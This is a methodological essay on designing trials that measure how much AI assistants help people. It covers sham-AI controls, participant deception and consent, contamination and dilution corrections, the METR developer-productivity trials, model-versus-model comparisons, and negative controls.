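Both failures exaggerate the value of the AI's content, so it is safer to treat the difference between real and mismatched help as an upper limit on that value, unless the mismatched replies sometimes helped by accident. A content-free group can show how much harm the mismatched replies do. If it scored 36% and the mismatched group scored 22%, misleading replies would probably explain the gap. Researchers can also check how many wrong answers in the mismatched group repeat something from the replies.

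Mismatched replies suit short tasks with one question and one answer, where people have little chance to test the assistant. For tasks with a long conversation, a weaker but genuine model is usually a better control.

### Checking that people believed the sham

*The Pervasive Problem With Placebos in Psychology*, by Walter Boot, Daniel Simons and colleagues, argues that even when the control group is given something to do, researchers can credit an improvement to the treatment only if both groups expected to improve by the same amount. *Controlling for Placebo Effects in Computerized Cognitive Training Studies* reviewed 19 studies of brain training and found that only four measured expectations. Ten had no active control group, and nine of those reported a positive effect.

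Researchers can check whether a sham is convincing by asking people in the sham and real groups how much they expect the assistant to help, before they use it and again partway through. Expectations that start out equal and then diverge suggest that people have recognized the sham. Hsu and colleagues chose not to ask because asking can itself change what people expect. One solution is to ask only a random subset of each group and compare their results with everyone else's.

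Researchers can also ask participants whether they think their assistant was real. If half of them have a sham, guessing would be right about 50% of the time. For comparison, in *Putting ChatGPT's Medical Advice to the (Turing) Test*, Nov, Singh and Mann (2023) told people that half of a set of medical replies came from a chatbot and half from clinicians, and people identified the source correctly about 65% of the time. A high rate in an uplift trial may mean that participants could recognize the sham, but this depends on when researchers ask, because by the end people who did well may conclude from their results that their assistant was real.

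Researchers should also ask participants whether they believed in the AI before revealing the deception. Kloft and colleagues asked afterwards. Of 64 people, 27 said they had fully believed in the AI, 27 said they had partly believed and 10 said they had not. Some may have claimed suspicions they never had. Von Felten and colleagues asked before the debriefing, and none of their participants suspected anything.

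The main analysis should still include the people who didn't believe the sham. They may be the most knowledgeable members of their group, so leaving them out would bias the comparison, as dropout can.

### Deceiving participants

Most shams require researchers to lie to participants. Kosch et al., Kloft et al. and von Felten et al. all had ethics committee approval, told participants the truth afterwards and gave them another chance to withdraw their consent or data. Researchers should report how many people withdraw from each group, since uneven withdrawals can bias the comparison.

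The stakes were low in those experiments. Believing in a fake mouse for half an hour does a participant little harm. In a trial as long as the one by Hong and colleagues, however, participants would waste a lot of effort on eight weeks of wrong answers. In a laboratory or clinic, false advice could also be dangerous, and debriefing people afterwards would not undo an injury. If pay depends on performance, the sham group also loses money unless the researchers make up the difference.

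Participants can agree in advance to the possibility of a sham. *Appropriate controls for digital therapeutic clinical trials* describes how people in drug trials learn during consent that researchers will assign their treatment at random. An uplift trial could similarly tell everyone that some assistants give unhelpful answers. This is more honest than hiding the sham, but it makes both groups more suspicious, so the trial no longer measures how people behave when they fully trust their AI.

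Another option is to avoid deception. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants decided how to divide possible lottery winnings between themselves and a charity after talking to an AI, another person or nobody. The researchers assured everyone that the study involved no deception. A human adviser provides attention and conversation, as a sham would, but also gives real advice, so this design compares two sources of help and cannot isolate the effect of expectation.

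### Bias to remove, or part of the effect

Researchers disagree about whether an uplift trial should remove the effect of expectation. Robin Welsch, who worked on both the word-puzzle and letter experiments, thinks it should. In *Just believing that an AI is helping boosts your performance*, an article from the Finnish AI research centre FCAI, he argues that the placebo effect may have skewed many studies in favour of AI. Simons makes a practical case in an Illinois News Bureau article. He doesn't want schools to change their curricula, or older people to buy brain-training games, if the benefits come only from expecting to improve. Such benefits might fade with the novelty, and something cheaper might produce them just as well.

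The opposing argument is that people who get AI in real life know they have it. If confidence in the tool makes them attempt harder problems, that is an effect of giving them access, and a trial that removes that effect measures a situation that will rarely occur. Paskov and colleagues say expectation can be interpreted either as a confound or as an integral part of realistic AI use.

Psychotherapy researchers have had a similar argument for years. Locher, Gaab and Blease (2018), in *When a Placebo Is Not a Placebo*, describe serious conceptual and practical problems with placebo controls for talking treatments. *Psychotherapy and Placebos* discusses a more radical claim by Kirsch, Wampold and Kelley that if a placebo effect is any effect without a physical cause, all of psychotherapy is a placebo, so distinguishing placebo from treatment makes no sense there. The paper replies that this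 relies on an unhelpful everyday definition of "placebo". The claim is also less convincing for AI, because a chatbot's answer to a factual question is right or wrong whatever the user believes about it. Separating content from expectation is therefore meaningful, even if it is hard.

Which effect matters depends on the decision. An employer choosing whether to give staff an assistant should care about the total effect, 18 points in the invented example, because the staff will know they have it. The employer should mainly worry about whether the benefit lasts, which a longer trial would test better than a sham would. A government assessing whether releasing a model would make a dangerous task easier also needs the total effect, because people who misuse AI have expectations about it too.

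The 12 points from content matter more to a developer who wants to claim that a model's answers improve people's work, or to researchers who want to know why an assistant helps. They also matter when a new model is heavily publicized. If people expect more from it than from its predecessor, a trial that tells them which model they are using could show an improvement even if the two models' answers were equally good. Hiding the models' names would remove much of that bias without a sham, because both groups would be using a real AI.

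For most uplift trials, the total uplift is the right main result, and a sham group is an optional addition to help explain it. Existing experiments give little reason to think expectation accounts for much of the uplift on short, objectively scored tasks. The case for a sham group is stronger when the outcome is a rating, such as satisfaction or perceived productivity, because expectation could affect the rating directly.

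## When no AI-free comparison group exists

Even a trial with sham help needs participants who will go without real AI for a while, and they are getting harder to find. Researchers who can't form an AI-free group have to compare the AI group with people who use some AI, people who used to have it, or people from an earlier period.

### How the untreated group disappears

Search engines and other everyday tools now include AI, so even a strict ban on AI doesn't fully prevent its use. In a 2025 trial, software developers were not allowed to use generative AI for some tasks but could still use search engines, which sometimes use AI in the background.

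Contamination is a second problem, because anyone in the control group with an internet connection can open a chatbot. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees contrasted this with drug trials, where patients in the control group probably can't get hold of the drug.

Some people also refuse to take part. Those who rely most on AI have the most to lose from joining a control group, so a trial may recruit mainly people who can easily do without it. METR had this problem when it tried to repeat its developer trial.

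### The METR developer trial

Between February and June 2025, METR paid 16 experienced developers $150 an hour to work on open-source software. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) report in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* that the developers had worked on their projects for five years on average.

Each developer listed real tasks, such as fixing a bug, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided, for each task, whether they could use AI. If so, they could use any AI tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, along with Anthropic's Claude models. The developers defined the tasks before the coin flip, so they could not look more productive with AI by splitting one job into several small ones.

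The trial measured time instead of success. The effect was

S = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI) − 1,

so a negative S means that AI saved time. The developers completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without it. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had cut it by 20%.

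The interval only just excludes zero, with an implied p-value of about 0.03. The estimate also depends on an adjustment for task difficulty. AI-allowed tasks took 34% longer in the raw averages, but Becker and colleagues found from the developers' forecasts that chance had made those tasks slightly harder. Adjusting for the forecasts is legitimate because the developers made them before each task was randomly assigned.

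One trial with 16 people can't show how much the effect varies between settings. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study*, a reanalysis, therefore uses estimates of how much effects vary between studies in medicine and economics. If AI's effect varied as much, repeated trials could plausibly give anything from a 55% reduction in time to a 193% increase, and the probability that AI slows developers down on average would be 66% to 79%. These figures rely heavily on the borrowed estimates, but they are a reason not to treat the METR trial's 19% slowdown as a general fact about AI and programming.

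### Developers who would not work without AI

METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. The table shows the results METR (2026) published the following February.

| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial (16 people) | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning (10 people) | −18% | −38% to +9% |
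| Second trial, new (47 people) | −4% | −15% to +9% |

AI seems to have saved time in the second trial, but both confidence intervals include zero. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) calls the new data an unreliable signal. More developers were declining to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. The lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, probably made this worse.

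Among developers who did join, 30% to 50% told METR in a survey that they had not submitted some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

In an invented example, a developer has 100 tasks of equal length. AI would save 10% of the time on 60 of them and 60% on the other 40, so the average saving is 30%. If the developer withholds 20 of the 40 tasks with the larger saving, the average saving on the remaining tasks is 22.5%. If the developer withholds all 40, it is 10%. The coin flip still gives an unbiased estimate for the tasks that developers submit, but it provides no information about the tasks they withhold.

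Other problems affected tasks after the coin flip. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. Others ran AI agents, which work on their own for long periods, and did something else while they waited, so they found it hard to say how long a task had taken. METR thinks its estimates probably understate how much time AI saved. That is plausible because withheld tasks and missing developers both lower the estimated savings, though errors in reported time could raise or lower them.

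METR considered several new designs. Shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay might persuade more people to accept a ban on AI. Giving everyone the same task would stop developers from withholding the tasks that suit AI best, but it would lose the realism of people working on their own projects. Randomising developers instead of tasks would also reduce withholding, but it would probably put off even more of the people who dislike working without AI, because half of them would lose it for the entire trial. It would also have less statistical power, since differences in skill between developers would no longer cancel out.

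### A control group with its own AI

In a trial with teachers in Turkey, the researchers didn't try to keep AI out of the control group. Sungu, Lira and Duckworth randomly gave some teachers an AI support tool while the rest taught as usual (*Generative AI Can Harm Teaching*). The trial followed 193 teachers and more than 2,800 students for ten weeks in spring 2025, according to a Hechinger Report article republished by KIRO 7. Kirschner's *Efficient ≠ Good* adds that it covered fourteen schools and that the tool used GPT-4o.

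Students' intrinsic motivation was 0.11 standard deviations lower when their teachers had the tool. Average scores on external exams did not change, but scores fell among students whose teachers had weaker results before the trial.

Teachers in the control group could use any other AI they liked, so the trial compared a tool tailored to the national curriculum with whatever teachers chose for themselves. Sungu told the Hechinger Report that the findings might understate the risks of relying on AI-generated materials. That would be true if other AI tools also reduced students' motivation, because the control group would then have been affected too, but not if the problem was specific to the tailored tool.

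### Correcting for dilution

Contamination makes the observed uplift smaller, and researchers can sometimes work out by how much. Suppose that using AI raises everyone's chance of success by 20 percentage points, and that 90% of the AI group and 30% of the control group use it (invented numbers). The observed uplift is

(0.9 × 20) − (0.3 × 20) = 18 − 6 = 12 points.

Dividing by the difference in use recovers the effect of using AI:

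12 ÷ (0.9 − 0.3) = 20 points.

The 12-point figure correctly measures the effect of being assigned to the AI group when many people would use AI anyway, not the effect of using AI. The effect of assignment may be what an employer wants to know.

AI does not help everyone equally. In 1996, the economists Joshua Angrist and Guido Imbens and the statistician Donald Rubin showed what the division estimates when the effect differs between people. The invented table below groups participants by how they respond to their assignment.

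| Participants | Share | Success in AI group | Success in control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would use AI in either group | 30% | 70% | 70% |
| Would use AI only if assigned to it | 60% | 50% | 30% |
| Would not use AI in either group | 10% | 20% | 20% |
| Everyone | 100% | 53% | 41% |

The difference is again 12 points, and all of it comes from the 60% of people whose use depended on their assignment, so the 20-point effect applies only to them. The keenest users had AI in both groups, so the trial can't show whether AI raised their success by 5 points or 50. This is a serious limitation when studying developers who refuse to work without AI, since the effect may be largest for them.

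The division also requires several assumptions, including that assignment affects success only by changing whether people use AI. If the AI group's training included general advice that raised everyone's success by 3 points, the observed difference would be 15 points. Dividing by 0.6 would then give 25 instead of 20, increasing the bias from 3 points to 5.

The correction also requires that nobody does the opposite of their assignment, such as using AI only because the researchers told them not to. "Using AI" must also mean the same thing in both groups. If people in the control group used AI only briefly and got half the benefit, the observed difference would be 18 − 3 = 15 points, and the corrected figure would again be 25.

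The teacher trial shows how much this last assumption could matter. Suppose, using invented figures, that 80% of the teachers with the tailored tool used it and 40% of the control group used some other AI. If all AI tools have the same effect, the corrected fall in motivation is 0.11 ÷ 0.4 = 0.28 standard deviations. If the control group's tools have no effect, it is 0.11 ÷ 0.8 = 0.14.

#### Measuring use and keeping everyone in

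Researchers need to know how many people in each group used AI. Paskov and colleagues' interviewees suggested monitoring the control group and offering an "amnesty" after the trial to participants who admit to using AI. METR recorded developers' screens. In the recordings that Becker and colleagues labelled in detail, developers used AI on about 84% of the tasks that allowed it and on three of the 54 that did not. A rough correction for this gap between assigned and actual use would raise the estimated slowdown from 19% to about 25%. The correction should probably be smaller, because the 84% leaves out AI autocomplete, which developers used on most of the AI-allowed tasks.

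Some interviewees also proposed excluding people who broke the rules. This is risky because it removes the most successful people from the control group while leaving similar people in the AI group. In the table, excluding the control group's AI users would lower that group's success rate to about 29%, and the uplift would appear to be 24 points. It is better to keep everyone in their assigned group and divide the difference in success rates by the difference in AI use.

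Like spillover, contamination leaves a permutation test of the sharp null valid but reduces the trial's power. If 30% of people succeed without AI, a trial needs about 90 people per group to detect an undiluted 20-point effect with 80% power at an alpha of 0.05, and about 260 per group to detect the diluted 12-point effect. Dividing the estimate by 0.6 corrects for the dilution but doesn't restore the lost precision, because it also divides the standard error by 0.6.

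### Randomly encouraging people to use AI

Researchers who can't forbid AI can randomise encouragement to use it. They might give half of the participants a free subscription or regular reminders, but let everyone choose whether to use AI. They then calculate the difference in average success between the two groups, counting everyone whether or not they used AI, and divide it by the difference in AI use.

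Suppose 70% of the encouraged group and 50% of the others use AI, and the encouraged group's success rate is 4 points higher. The estimated effect of using AI is 4 ÷ 0.2 = 20 points. If the 4-point difference has a standard error of 3 points, the estimated effect has a standard error of 15 points and a 95% confidence interval from about −9 to 49. Researchers would need about 25 times as many people to match the precision of a trial in which everyone followed their assignment.

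Weak encouragement magnifies bias as well. If the reminders made people work a little harder and added 1 point to their success, the estimate would be 5 points too high. Researchers should choose encouragement that makes AI easier to get without helping with the task, so a free subscription is usually better than a training course.

In an encouragement trial, nobody has to give up AI, so people who would refuse to join an ordinary control group may agree to take part. However, regular users will keep using AI with or without encouragement, so the result describes only people who were undecided. A company might use such a trial to estimate the effect of buying subscriptions for hesitant staff, but it would learn almost nothing about the value of AI to its heaviest users.

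### Taking AI away from regular users

A withdrawal trial starts with people who already use AI and randomly takes it away from some of them. ICH E10, a guideline on control groups that drug regulators adopted in 2000, describes a similar design for drug trials, in which all patients first take the drug and some then switch to a placebo at random. It warns that the effect may look larger than it would in the general population, because patients who didn't benefit or couldn't tolerate the drug have already dropped out. Regular AI users are a selected group in the same way, since people who find AI useless tend to stop using it.

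A withdrawal trial correctly estimates what its participants lose over the period of the trial. But the loss need not equal what they gained when they first got access:

loss = success with AI − success after losing AI

gain = success with AI − success of the same people if they had never had AI.

The gain from using AI equals the loss from withdrawing it only if former users do as well as they would have done without ever using it. Suppose people succeed 50% of the time with AI, would have succeeded 30% of the time if they had never used it, and succeed 22% of the time when it is withdrawn after a year. The gain is 20 percentage points and the loss is 28. If they had learned from the AI and succeeded 38% of the time after withdrawal, the loss would be only 12 points.

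There is evidence that using AI can either weaken or improve people's unaided performance. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a field experiment with about 1,000 high-school students. Students who had practised maths with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot scored 17% lower than the control group when they later took an exam without it. Bastani and colleagues suggest that students had used the chatbot as a crutch. Adding safeguards to the chatbot largely prevented the harm. Withdrawing the ordinary chatbot would therefore make it look more valuable than it had been, because part of the drop in performance would come from the damage it had done to students' own skills. In the trial by Autor and colleagues, senior patent lawyers' unaided work improved after months of access to AI, so withdrawal would have made their drafting assistant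 look less valuable.

Becker and colleagues point out that even in an ordinary trial, a decline in developers' unaided skills could look like a growing speed-up from AI.

The measured loss also depends on how long people have been without AI. On the first day, they may lose time finding old tools and remembering how to use them. After several weeks, they may have recovered much of their lost performance. A trial should therefore measure success more than once during the withdrawal and report how the loss changes over time.

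Asking people what they would give up to keep AI is much easier. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that when the company asked its researchers what they would trade to keep advanced coding agents for three months, the median answers were 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. These answers show that the researchers value the agents highly, but they don't measure how much work would suffer without them. The researchers may also misjudge that effect, since developers in METR's first trial were wrong even about whether AI had made them faster.

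### Comparing a new model with an old one

If everyone insists on having AI, researchers can randomise which AI they get. METR tried this in a 2026 pilot that gave every participant eight hours of active working time to make the same AI training code run faster, using either Anthropic's Opus 4.6 or its newer Fable 5. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports that the Fable 5 group reached the Opus 4.6 group's eight-hour performance after about 4.4 hours, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

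The comparison is randomised, and nobody has to work without AI. But the null hypothesis is now that Fable 5 helps no more than Opus 4.6, so the result doesn't show how much either model adds to unaided work. The result also comes from a single task, and the ratio might be quite different on another.

Drug researchers face the same problem when a placebo would be unethical because an effective treatment already exists. They often run a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new drug is at most slightly worse than the existing one. Two conditions in the guidance on these trials also apply well to AI.

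#### Could the trial have detected a difference?

ICH E10 calls the first condition assay sensitivity, the ability of a trial to distinguish an effective treatment from a less effective or ineffective one. If two drugs perform equally in a trial, both may have worked or neither may have. This is a concern for conditions such as depression, where trials of effective drugs often fail to show an advantage over a placebo.

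Suppose 90% of people succeed with each of two AI models. Both models might be very useful, or the task might be so easy that 90% would have succeeded without any AI. Careless scoring and participants who ignore the AI also make groups look alike. A finding of "no difference" is therefore uninformative unless the researchers have other evidence that the trial could have detected one.

The METR pilot doesn't have this problem if its result is real, because it found a difference. When researchers expect two models to be similar, they can add a third group that uses a much weaker model. If the trial can't distinguish a strong model from a weak one, similar results for the two strong models are little evidence that the models are similar. A small AI-free group is better still, if researchers choose its members at random from people willing to work without AI.

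#### Inferring the missing comparison

Researchers may still want to know how the new model compares with no AI at all. If an earlier trial compared the old model with no AI, they can add the two differences, as they would in a single trial with three groups. In an invented example, a new trial finds that the new model adds 8 points to the old one, with a standard error of 4. An earlier trial found that the old model added 12 points to unaided work, with a standard error of 5. The inferred total is 8 + 12 = 20 points. If the trials are independent, its standard error is

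√(4² + 5²) = 6.4 points,

and the 95% interval runs from about 7 to 33. Drug researchers call the missing group a putative placebo.

The sum is valid only if the old model would still add 12 points for the people and tasks in the new trial. This second condition is called the constancy assumption. It is hard to meet even for drugs, because patients and standard care change over the years, and for AI it may fail within months. People learn to use a model better, which increases its effect, as does any decline in their unaided skills. The effect may shrink if a company changes the old model or if the new trial uses a task on which it helps less. If the old model now adds only 5 points, the true total is 13.

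The 6.4-point standard error doesn't include any of this. If researchers think the old effect could easily have drifted by about 6 points in either direction, they can treat that as an extra standard error. The total standard error becomes √(4² + 5² + 6²) = 8.8, and the interval widens to about 3 to 37. The 6 is a judgement, so they should explain it and show the result for other values.

Drug regulators often use the low end of the old drug's confidence interval instead of its best estimate, which is cautious when the main danger is approving a useless drug. Here the low end is about 12 − 10 = 2 points, for a total of 10. In a trial of a dangerous task, the main danger is underestimating how much AI helps, so the cautious choice is the high end, about 12 + 10 = 22 points, for a total of 30.

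### Comparing with the past

Without any randomised comparison, researchers can compare people who use AI now with similar people from before they had it. This works only if everything else that affects success stayed the same, or if the researchers accurately correct for what changed.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) uses Anthropic's past as a baseline to examine whether AI is speeding up the company's research. Although it isn't an uplift trial, it also lacks an AI-free comparison group, because there is no second Anthropic working without AI. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's estimate that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR tentatively attributed about 80%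 of the acceleration to AI use.

The estimate depends heavily on the earlier pace of progress. METR acknowledged that progress between 2023 and 2025 might have been unusually slow, in which case a normal pace would look like an acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how analysts treat the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if they include other companies' models. Outsiders can't fully check the reasoning because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

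A comparison is stronger when some people get AI later than others. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, study 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times, using records of 300 million work events. Their method, difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in firms that have not yet adopted the tools from the change in firms that have. If output rose by 30% in firms with the tools and 10% in firms without them (invented figures), the estimated effect would be 20 percentage points. Chen and Stratton found that AI increased coding productivity, but that the gains did not fully carry through to the software that firms produced, partly because code written with AI agents took longer to review.

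Subtracting the other firms' change removes trends that affect everyone, such as better computers, but not differences in trends between the two groups. If early adopters were already growing faster, the estimate would include some of their growth as an effect of AI. Comparing the firms' trends before adoption is a useful check, though trends that matched then could still have diverged later.

Randomising the order of a roll-out would avoid the problem. One person interviewed by Paskov and colleagues called phased launches an underused opportunity, because companies often can't give a new tool to everyone at once anyway. The comparison lasts only until the last group gets the tool, and it works best if people still waiting can't easily get something similar elsewhere.

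### Putting limits on the effect

When the data can't give a single answer, researchers can calculate the smallest and largest effects consistent with the data. In the dilution table, the effect is 20 points for the 60% of people whose use of AI depended on their assignment. The 30% who always used AI succeeded 70% of the time. Their success rate without it could have been anywhere from 0% to 100%, so AI could have changed it by −30 to +70 points. By the same reasoning, AI could change the success rate of the 10% who never used it by −20 to +80 points.

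The average effect for everyone is then between

(0.6 × 20) + (0.3 × −30) + (0.1 × −20) = 1 point

and

(0.6 × 20) + (0.3 × 70) + (0.1 × 80) = 41 points.

This range doesn't include sampling error, which would widen it further. It is too wide for many decisions, but it doesn't rely on guesses about the people whom the trial couldn't observe under both conditions. If we also assume that AI lowers neither group's success on average, the range narrows to 12 to 41 points.

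Bounds are harder to calculate for outcomes without a maximum, such as the time a task takes. METR could say that its late-2025 estimates were probably too low, but it could not calculate by how much, because a withheld task might have taken 20 or 200 hours without AI.

### Ranking the options

The table lists the approaches roughly in order of how much they assume, starting with the least.

| Approach | What it estimates | Main assumptions beyond random assignment |
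|---|---|---|
| New model against old | What the new model adds to the old one | None |
| AI group against a control group that uses some AI | The effect of assignment, given existing AI use | None |
| Randomised withdrawal | What regular users lose | None for the loss; no lasting effect of past use if it stands for the gain |
| Dilution correction or encouragement | The effect on people whose use changed | Assignment works only through AI use; nobody does the opposite; use means the same in both groups |
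| Inferred comparison with no AI | The new model's total effect | The old model's effect has not changed |
| Staggered adoption, not randomised | The effect on adopters | Adopters and others would have followed the same trend |
| Historical control group | The change since people had no AI | Nothing else changed, or researchers corrected for it |

Any of these can be accompanied by bounds or by a negative control, which is a comparison on which AI is known to have no effect. A negative control can reveal some of the biases in the lower rows.

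The approach with the fewest assumptions isn't always the right one, because it may not answer the researchers' question. If they need an estimate against no AI, they may have to infer it. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)*, developers who report AI benchmark results without a human baseline should explain why they have none and justify the comparison they use instead. The same rule would suit these trials. For the hypothetical 20-point total, researchers would report that 8 points came from a current randomised comparison and 12 from an older trial, and explain why they think the older result still holds.

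## Tasks and comparisons where the true effect is zero

A negative control is a task or comparison on which researchers know that the AI's true effect is zero, so any difference too large to be chance is a sign of bias. Negative controls can often reveal bias from grading, dropout or anything else that happens after randomisation, which shuffling group labels can't do because it accounts only for chance.

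Suppose the AI group scores 8 points higher than the control group on the main task of a trial. Both groups also summarise a short lecture by hand, with every phone and computer locked away, and the AI group scores 5 points higher on that task too. The AI wrote none of the summaries, so the 5-point gap may exist because the graders favour the AI group, or because the control group felt disappointed and stopped trying. Either bias would probably inflate the 8-point gap as well.

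*Negative Controls* (Lipsitch, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Cohen, 2010) popularised the term "negative control" in epidemiology. It took inspiration from experimental researchers, who often include a test condition that leaves out a key ingredient, according to *Negative controls and how to use them* (Bots, Schultze and colleagues, 2026). Epidemiologists often can't randomise, so they worry that the groups they compare differed from the start. Randomisation removes that worry from an uplift trial, but participants still know whether they have the AI. *Detection bias and the role of negative control outcomes* (Núñez and Matthews, 2025) recommends negative controls for medical trials with the same weakness, such as one that randomly assigned people to wear surgical masks and then asked them about symptoms. People who felt protected may have been less likely to blame a cough on an infection, which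 would make masks look more effective than they were.

### Four kinds of negative control

| Negative control | What researchers compare | Bias it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| A/A comparison | Two groups with the same tool | Faulty randomisation, differences between rooms or graders, errors in the analysis |
| Task on which the AI cannot help | The AI group and the control group on that task | Unequal effort, generous grading, leaked answers |
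| Outcome fixed before access began | The earlier scores of people who stayed in each group | Selective dropout |
| Relabelled work | Marks for the same work under the labels "AI" and "no AI" | Graders' expectations |

An A/A comparison treats two groups identically except for one feature that might affect the results. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, the AI group and the control group worked in separate spaces. Randomly splitting the control group between two such spaces would show how much the space mattered, but would leave fewer people in each.

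Analysts can also run A/A comparisons on data they already have. They randomly split the control group in two a thousand times and apply the planned test to each split. A sound test at the 0.05 level should give a significant result in no more than about 5% of the splits. A much higher rate would mean the test is faulty, perhaps because it treats each person's correlated answers as independent. But an A/A comparison can't reveal bias that comes from knowing who has the AI, because that knowledge is the same for both halves of the control group.

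Tasks on which the AI cannot help are hard to find. In *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues report a trial that 573 management consultants at Boston Consulting Group began. They designed three data science tasks that ChatGPT could not solve by itself, but consultants with ChatGPT still scored 49, 20 and 17 percentage points higher than the control group on the coding, statistics and prediction tasks. They also cite an experiment in which workers with AI did worse than those without it on tasks beyond the model's abilities. Access to AI can therefore greatly raise or lower performance on tasks that the AI cannot do by itself.

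A safer choice is a short task on unrelated material, with no devices in the room. It needs its own time limit, or the AI group could do better by using time it saved on other tasks. To check for leaked answers, researchers can include a question that nobody could answer honestly, such as one asking for a code number that appears only in the marking guide. Both groups should score zero on it.

Outcomes from before access began are certain nulls, because the AI could not have affected them. Among everyone in the original groups, any difference in earlier scores comes from chance, so we learn little from comparing them. The comparison is more useful among the people who stayed, because if weaker participants left the AI group, those who remain will have higher earlier scores than those who remain in the control group.

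In the consultant trial, 487 of the 573 people submitted both of their assigned tasks. An earlier version of the paper, *GenAI as an Exoskeleton*, compares 16 background characteristics of those who finished in each group. The smallest p-value was 0.092, which is unremarkable among 16 comparisons. But characteristics such as gender and office location are weak predictors of who gives up on a hard task. On the coding task alone, 167 people in the AI group submitted work, compared with 133 in the control group. Wiles and colleagues calculated how much this difference could change the estimated effect. Assuming that AI access made nobody less likely to submit, the effect was still at least 47 points.

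In a relabelling check, researchers take a set of finished answers, label a random half "written with AI" and send them all to graders. The label is the only systematic difference between the halves, so a gap in scores too large to be chance comes from the graders' expectations. The check is more precise if two graders score each answer, one with the label and one without, because the answer's quality then cancels out. It can miss bias in a grader who recognises an AI's writing style and ignores the label.

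### What makes a negative control valid

According to Bots and colleagues, Lipsitch and colleagues set two conditions. The treatment must have no effect on the negative control, and the control must be open to the same biases as the main result. Eggers, Tuñón and Dafoe (2023), in *Placebo Tests for Causal Inference*, express this by splitting each estimate into parts:

main estimate = true effect + bias + chance error

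control estimate = 0 + control's bias + chance error.

The control is informative only if its bias tends to appear when the main estimate has one, and to disappear when it doesn't.

Núñez and Matthews describe a control that fails the second condition. A study of a drug that can raise blood potassium used broken bones as its negative control. Doctors find high potassium mainly by testing for it, and they test people on the drug more often. A broken bone usually sends someone to hospital whatever drug they take, so fractures could not reveal the effect of extra testing. Similarly, a computer-marked multiple-choice test can't reveal whether graders favour one group's essays.

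Social scientists call these checks placebo tests. Eggers and colleagues classify them by whether they change the outcome, the treatment or the population. They illustrate all three with a study of whether Russian television news influenced a Ukrainian election in 2014. Places with a better signal for Russian news voted more for pro-Russian parties, but they might have been more pro-Russian anyway. The study checked whether signal quality was related to the share of Russian speakers, an outcome that the broadcasts could not have changed. It then replaced the news signal with the signal for Russian sports channels and found no similar link with voting. It also looked at people with satellite television, who did not rely on the transmitters, and again found no link.

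An uplift trial could find a similar population by accident if the AI service fails during some sessions. If the AI group still outscores the control group in those sessions, the AI's answers cannot be the reason. A lower score would be harder to interpret, since the failure might have frustrated people.

Passing a negative control is often weaker evidence of a sound trial than it seems. Suppose a sound trial has a 5% chance of failing the control and a biased trial has an 80% chance. A failure is then 16 times as likely in a biased trial, and a pass is nearly five times as likely in a sound one. But if the control task has so few participants that a biased trial fails it only 15% of the time, a pass is just 1.1 times as likely in a sound trial (0.95 ÷ 0.85) and provides hardly any evidence that the trial is sound.

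Gelman (2018) describes a common mistake in reading these results, which is to conclude that the design is sound because the effect on the main task is significant and the effect on the negative control is not. Suppose the main task shows an uplift of 8 points and the negative control shows 4, each with a standard error of 3. Only the first is significant at the 0.05 level. But if the errors are independent, the 4-point difference between them has a standard error of 4.2 and a p-value of about 0.35, so bias could account for much of the uplift. According to Eggers and colleagues, *An Equivalence Approach to Balance and Placebo Tests* (Hartman and Hidalgo, 2018) recommends reversing the null hypothesis, so that researchers assume there is bias unless the evidence rules it out.

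Negative controls can also miss errors that shrink a real effect, such as contamination, because an effect of zero cannot shrink. Bots and colleagues suggest that a positive control may detect these errors better. In an uplift trial, that would be a task researchers already know the AI helps with.

### Why an unaided quiz is not a null outcome

After the main task, researchers sometimes give both groups a quiz without AI. The true effect on quiz scores may not be zero, because working with AI may have changed what the AI group learned. Eggers and colleagues warn about this kind of case. An outcome measured before the treatment is a guaranteed null, but researchers who use a later one should explain why the treatment could not have affected it.

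The AI company Anthropic has published evidence that the effect on quiz scores can be large. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a trial of 52 software developers, who all first did a warm-up task without AI. They then had up to 35 minutes for two tasks that used Trio, a Python library that was new to them. Half of them, chosen at random, could use a GPT-4o assistant for these tasks. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz without AI.

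The AI group finished the tasks about two minutes sooner on average, which could easily be chance (p = 0.391). On the quiz, it scored 4.15 points lower out of 27 (p = 0.010). Those figures imply a 95% interval from about 1 to 7 points, so the AI group fairly clearly did worse, but by how much is uncertain. The 4.15-point gap is about 15 percentage points, slightly narrower than the 17-point gap in Anthropic's own summary, which gives average scores of 50% for the AI group and 67% for the comparison group.

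The true effect on the warm-up task was zero, because nobody had used the assistant yet. The AI group took 6.5 minutes on the task and the control group took 8, so if anything the AI group seems to have had slightly faster programmers. Adjusting for warm-up time reduced the control group's lead on the quiz about the library only from 0.74 to 0.73 standard deviations. Unequal progress doesn't explain that lead either, because the AI group got further. Everyone in it completed the second task, while four of the 26 people in the control group ran out of time.

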